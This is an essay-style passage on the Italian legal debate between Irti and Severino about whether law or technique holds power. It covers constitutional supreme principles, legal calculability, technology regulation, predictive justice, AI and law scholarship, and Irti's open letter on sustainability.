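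If the Italian parliament passed a statute barring members of a religious minority from teaching, the Constitutional Court could declare it illegitimate, and the statute would lose its effect the day after the decision was published. Irti replies that a constitution is also a law, which people made and can unmake. In his view, the court only checks whether one law has respected the limits set by another. This is correct, but to check those limits the court has to examine what the statute says, so Italian procedures cannot accept just any content. Donzelli thinks that Irti's picture fits the first half of the twentieth century better than today's constitutional states. He recalls a lecture of January 1940 in which Calamandrei compared the law to a foundry mould, which gives the same shape to the noblest and the basest metals.

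Suppose next that parliament puts the ban on teachers into the constitution, following the amendment procedure exactly. Irti wrote that constitutional norms can always be changed or revoked. Vogliotti answers with judgment 1146 of 1988, in which the court held that the constitution contains "supreme principles" whose essential content not even a constitutional amendment may alter. Under this doctrine, the court could strike down the amendment too.

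Irti could say that the doctrine is itself a decision, this time by judges, and Vogliotti partly agrees. He describes the judgment as a performative, an utterance that brings about what it states, as when an official pronounces a couple married. In his account, it succeeded because it won acceptance in legal culture, for moral and political reasons that the dictatorships had made obvious. That acceptance had a longer history. At a congress in Gardone in 1965, Italian judges had already rejected purely formal interpretation and claimed a share in carrying out the constitution's programme.

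The dispute is therefore about whether acceptance is just another kind of will. Irti had prepared his answer in *La tenaglia*, where he criticized the phrase "shared values". He argued that absolute values do not need anyone to share them, while values that need consent get their force from the will of those who consent. Donzelli replies that the values in the constitution are neither absolute nor arbitrary. Its authors took them from communities emerging from dictatorship and war, and were not free to choose just anything. Vogliotti adds that the constitution has no single author, since Catholics, liberals, socialists and communists converged on it after fighting fascism together.

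Irti's choice between the absolute and the will leaves out things that depend on people in general but on no particular person's decision. Nobody can abolish the Italian language by a vote, for example, although it would disappear if everyone stopped speaking it. The supreme principles may work in a similar way. As long as judges, officials and voters take them for granted, they limit what any majority can do. This is a good answer to the claim that any content can become law in Italy today. But the principles give no protection if most people change their minds together, and in that case Irti's theory still holds.

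Vogliotti knows this, and calls the constitution's foundation fragile. The legal philosopher Luigi Ferrajoli had proposed amending the constitution to state expressly that nobody may revise its supreme principles. Vogliotti shares the aim but thinks the amendment could backfire, because politicians who had written the protection into the text could later remove it. This objection is very close to Irti's view of written law. Vogliotti puts his trust in teaching and civic commitment, and quotes a speech that Calamandrei gave to young people in 1955. Calamandrei told them that the constitution is a piece of paper that does not move if he lets it fall, and that people have to put fuel into it every day to make it move.

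Vogliotti therefore proposed in 2019 that Irti's theory be read as a dystopia, a warning of what law could become. Three years later he was less sure that this dystopia lay in the future. In a note to his introduction in *L'arcipelago del diritto*, Vogliotti (2022) wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had exposed the weakness of the international legal barriers built since 1945. He called the war a strong argument for the nihilist thesis he was opposing.

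## Use of the exchange in Italian debates on technology, 2015–2026

In 2015 and 2016 Irti turned from legislators to judges, asking whether anyone can still predict what a court will decide. He called this predictability "calculability". His essay "Capitalismo e calcolabilità giuridica" ("Capitalism and legal calculability") appeared in 2015, and he reprinted it a year later in *Un diritto incalcolabile* ("An incalculable law"). Colaiori then combined this work with the dialogue to write about digital technology.

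### Why businesses need foreseeable judgments

Irti took the idea from the German sociologist Max Weber, who thought that capitalism needs courts whose decisions people can predict. A manufacturer planning a factory has to guess at costs, demand and government policy. The law is one more unknown, because any of the manufacturer's dealings with workers, banks, buyers and officials may end in court.

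Statutes reduce the uncertainty by describing types of case in advance, in the form "if A, then B". Italian lawyers call the description of A a *fattispecie*. For example, a statute may provide that if an appliance fails within two years, the seller must repair it. A judge compares a broken washing machine with the description and, if they match, orders the repair. The manufacturer can set money aside for such repairs. In *La crisi del circolo* ("The crisis of the circle"), the preface to the 2016 book, Irti explains that deciding the dispute, judging the facts and applying the law coincide in such a judgment.

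When judges rely on constitutional values or on general clauses such as good faith, which describe no type of case, they have no description to compare the facts with. A judge who asks whether a manufacturer treated a customer fairly is, in Irti's terms, taking a position on a situation. Appeals then lose their purpose, because a higher court can check whether a lower court matched the facts to a description correctly, but without a description it can only substitute its own sense of value for the first judge's.

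Irti quotes Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis. In 1934 Schmitt observed with approval that if judges read "good faith" according to the interests of the whole people, the entire law changes without any change to the statutes. By 1960 he was denouncing the "tyranny of values" and wanted statutes with measurable rules to restrain it. Irti says his point is that any regime can fill a general clause such as "good faith" with its own ideas, and that he isn't accusing anyone of Nazi sympathies.

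Irti inherits a well-known difficulty in Weber's theory. Industrial capitalism developed first in England, where judges made much of the law case by case, and merchants could still plan because courts followed precedent. Irti could answer that precedents also end up describing types of case. That seems right, but then Italian courts can do the same with good faith, and after enough judgments a lawyer can tell a client fairly well what the clause requires. Irti left some room for this, since he did not know whether future jurists would translate values into particular types of case or whether the old system would collapse.

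In a passage that Colaiori quotes, Irti warns that when people keep putting off decisions, nothing stops technique from organising the whole of human life. This qualifies his position in the dialogue, since the power to choose ends is worth little if the people who hold it do not use it in time.

### Rules that arrive late

Colaiori approaches her whole subject through the exchange. Her concern is that legislators write a rule after the technology exists, and by the time courts have worked out what the rule requires, engineers have moved on. Her examples include algorithmic trading, in which software sets the price, quantity and timing of orders with little or no human involvement, and the liability of internet providers. Legislators scattered the rules on liability over separate statutes on electronic commerce, copyright and privacy, and the courts added categories of their own, such as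 the "passive" provider.

Judges then have to patch the outdated rules with general clauses and values. So the speed of technique, which Colaiori takes from Severino's account of its limitless growth, helps produce the incalculable law that Irti complained of. This is her main addition to the exchange, and it is plausible.

She goes further and claims that a rule cannot govern a technique until people know roughly what the technique is and what it is for. Medicines are a counterexample, because no company may sell a new medicine in the European Union until a regulator has authorised it, and that rule already covers drugs nobody has invented yet. The rule works because it puts the burden of proof on the maker.

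Law can also lag behind technology without being subordinate to it. Italy banned asbestos in 1992, although industry had found it useful for decades, and the ban still stands. Many people died because of the delay. Severino could fairly reply that substitutes existed by 1992, so Italy lost little power by giving asbestos up.

### Technological neutrality

Legislators can reduce the delay by regulating a function without specifying the technology. Italy's 2003 electronic communications code calls this technological neutrality. It means that the authorities do not discriminate between technologies or impose one, though they may take reasonable measures to promote certain services whatever the technology. As Colaiori explains, any technology is acceptable if it guarantees what the rule requires. A better device can therefore come into use at once, but such rules are vaguer than rules about a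 particular object.

Colaiori thinks neutrality matches Severino's thesis almost perfectly. A neutral rule stays valid because it fits whatever engineers produce next, so she sees it as an effect of technique's speed and an expression of its power.

In clear cases this seems backwards. Suppose a statute requires every telephone service to give the emergency operator the caller's location within ten seconds. Engineers may use satellites or masts, but a company whose network can't meet that limit must change the network or leave the market. Parliament has set the end and the engineers supply the means, which is the division of work that Irti defended. A function-based rule can even be a ban. Without naming the new grain, State A's parliament could ban any crop that kills more than a small share of wild insects, and the ban would also cover the next grain.

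Colaiori has a better case when legislators leave the function vague. If a statute requires only "adequate" security, the engineers who write industry standards will often decide what is adequate, and they have reason to define it by what their products already do. She also notes that neutral rules protect technological development, so the growth of technique may be among the legislators' own aims. The form of the rule therefore does not settle the dispute, and it is more useful to ask whether the rule ever makes engineers forgo something they could build.

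### Predictive justice

Colaiori is wary of predictive justice, the use of software to estimate the outcome of a case from earlier judgments. Drawing on a book about digital justice by Antoine Garapon and Jean Lassègue, she calls the result an "announcement". The program works from fixed premises and combines past decisions, whereas a judge can re-examine the premises. A court that adopts the announcement brings a prejudgment into its ruling. She accepts that lawyers like such tools because they are quick and cheap, but insists that the output is not the decision and must not weaken the primacy of the human authority who decides.

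This is also a problem for Irti, because predictive software provides the foreseeability that his manufacturer wanted. Judges who decide by values may still have steady habits, and a program can forecast those habits without any *fattispecie*. Irti had foreseen this change and disliked it. Colaiori cites his remark that a statistical result was replacing the legal case.

The difference matters to the person who loses, because she can argue that the statute's description does not fit her facts but has no such argument against a frequency. For an investor, however, a reliable forecast may be nearly as useful as a clear statute. Capitalism may therefore need predictable courts without needing the kind of law that Irti defended.

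### Making the rule together with the machine

Colaiori's remedy is to build rule-making into the production process, so that each new product arrives with its legal rule. Writing the rule would force people to choose a purpose, and they could neutralise techniques that serve none.

She doubts that software could legislate, because somebody would still control the code and the information it produces. Her notes include an example from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett. A legislature states only its goal, safe and quick travel, and machines calculate a personal speed limit for every driver. A driver with twelve years' experience might get a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. Formally, the legislature has chosen the end, as Irti requires. But safety and speed conflict, and unless the legislature says how much risk is acceptable to save a minute, the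 programmers will decide.

The remedy has a similar weakness, because the people who understand a new product early enough to write rules for it are mostly the people building it. Unless lawmakers can also stop the work, Severino could describe the resulting rules as law produced by technique.

In her conclusion, Colaiori also defends human rights set down in written texts, and statutes with defined types of case, as a constant amid competing forces. She would treat information as a common good, which people could sell at a fair price but not use to accumulate capital. Permanent rights and rapidly changing technical rules can coexist, but then the main limit on technique is the rights, which people can write long before the product exists.

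### Artificial intelligence

Other writers have drawn on Irti or Severino without addressing their dispute. De Vivo (2023) starts from Irti's book on the market and argues that artificial intelligence now defines its own legal order, which affects human beings more deeply than the market did. On this account, public regulation becomes secondary, partly because individuals agree to it, more or less freely, through contracts. Irti's reply to believers in a natural market also applies to this argument, since these contracts still depend on courts and legislators.

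Recanati (2024), in *L'Intelligenza Artificiale e il senso del diritto*, cites Severino and Irti once each but does not cite their dialogue. He takes from Severino the idea that technique is turning from a means into an end, without repeating Severino's reasons for it, and calls the dream of artificial intelligence the fullest expression of that change. His own argument owes much more to Bruno Romano, Irti's old critic, and to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the chatbot Eliza in the 1960s.

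Recanati argues that if law is a set of formal rules whose validity depends on power, machines will inevitably replace jurists. But he thinks law is a search for what is just, which requires empathy and a free person who takes responsibility for the decision. He supports legal limits on artificial intelligence but thinks that rules imposed from above will fail unless people also learn to limit themselves.

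Recanati worries that predictable law invites machines to take over, which is almost the reverse of Irti's fear that judges who follow values become unpredictable. Irti would deny that applying a statute is mechanical, since he accepted that interpreters contribute something of their own. Recanati's claim that these machines can neither ask questions nor doubt is also weak, because current systems do ask for clarification and correct themselves, whatever goes on inside them. His point about responsibility is stronger. A person who loses a case can demand reasons from a judge who is accountable for them, and a better program would not change that.

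Outside legal scholarship, references to Severino are easier to find than references to the dialogue. In the Giornale di Brescia's *Superintelligenze e principio del limite* (2026), the columnist Sara Bignotti applied his idea of a conflict between capitalism and technology to the debate over advanced artificial intelligence. She observed that roles had reversed, since American politicians, who should have been setting limits, wanted none, while technology companies had begun to slow down for ethical and economic reasons. Her column is better evidence of the reach of Severino's philosophy than of his exchange with Irti. The reversal is still relevant to their dispute, because a state may have all the legal power that Irti claimed for it and not want to use it.

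### Irti's open letter on sustainability

Irti's last restatement of the problem concerned business and the environment. His "Lettera aperta sul potere planetario dell'insostenibile" ("Open letter on the planetary power of the unsustainable") opens *Dottrine generali della sostenibilità*, a volume that Andrea Genovese and Maria Barela edited after a conference in Viterbo. Luca Romano reviewed it in *il Giornale* in September 2026, three months after Irti's death, under the title "Irti e gli 'utopisti'".

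Irti called sustainability a word "as decisive as it is vague", and went back to its root, "sustain", which he took to mean both holding up and holding back. He wrote that the capitalist economy needs to be held back. An enterprise exists to make a profit, and the idea of profit contains no limit, so the limit has to come from outside. He also denied that capitalists could make the protection of nature their goal. If they did, the structure of the enterprise would have to change with its purpose, and the result would no longer be capitalism.

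Severino had used the same reasoning about companies to show that technique would displace capitalism, whereas Irti used it to show that people have to choose between endless profit and the planet.

Giuseppe Guizzi replied that sustainability is not a new legal category. Once defined as protection of the environment, safety or human rights, it refers to values that Italian law already contains. Article 41 of the constitution, which forbids private enterprise to conflict with "social utility", may already provide much of this protection. Mauro Pennasilico took nearly the opposite view, that the constitutional protection of the environment and climate should change how jurists understand property and contract, including how they decide whether a contract is lawful and deserves protection.

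Giuseppe Ferri jr. distinguished the enterprise, which involves many people's interests, from the company, which remains an instrument of investment for profit. Directors must pursue sustainability when the law turns it into specific duties, but otherwise profit comes first.

Suppose a cement company could save money with a dirtier kiln. In Ferri's view, its directors must obey any emission limit, but should choose the cheaper kiln if it stays within that limit. In Pennasilico's view, a court might also consider the climate when examining the company's contracts. That could catch harms that legislators had overlooked, but Irti thought nobody could foresee judgments of this kind. Ferri's specific duties are closer to the calculable law that Irti wanted, and they answer the letter's question directly by showing that law can restrain a for-profit enterprise without changing its purpose.

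But the brake works only where the law applies. The cement company's owners will still want the cheaper kiln, and they may build it in a country with no emission limit. Irti calls the power of the unsustainable "planetary" in his title, and he had earlier argued that states can respond to a planetary economy by extending their law through treaties.
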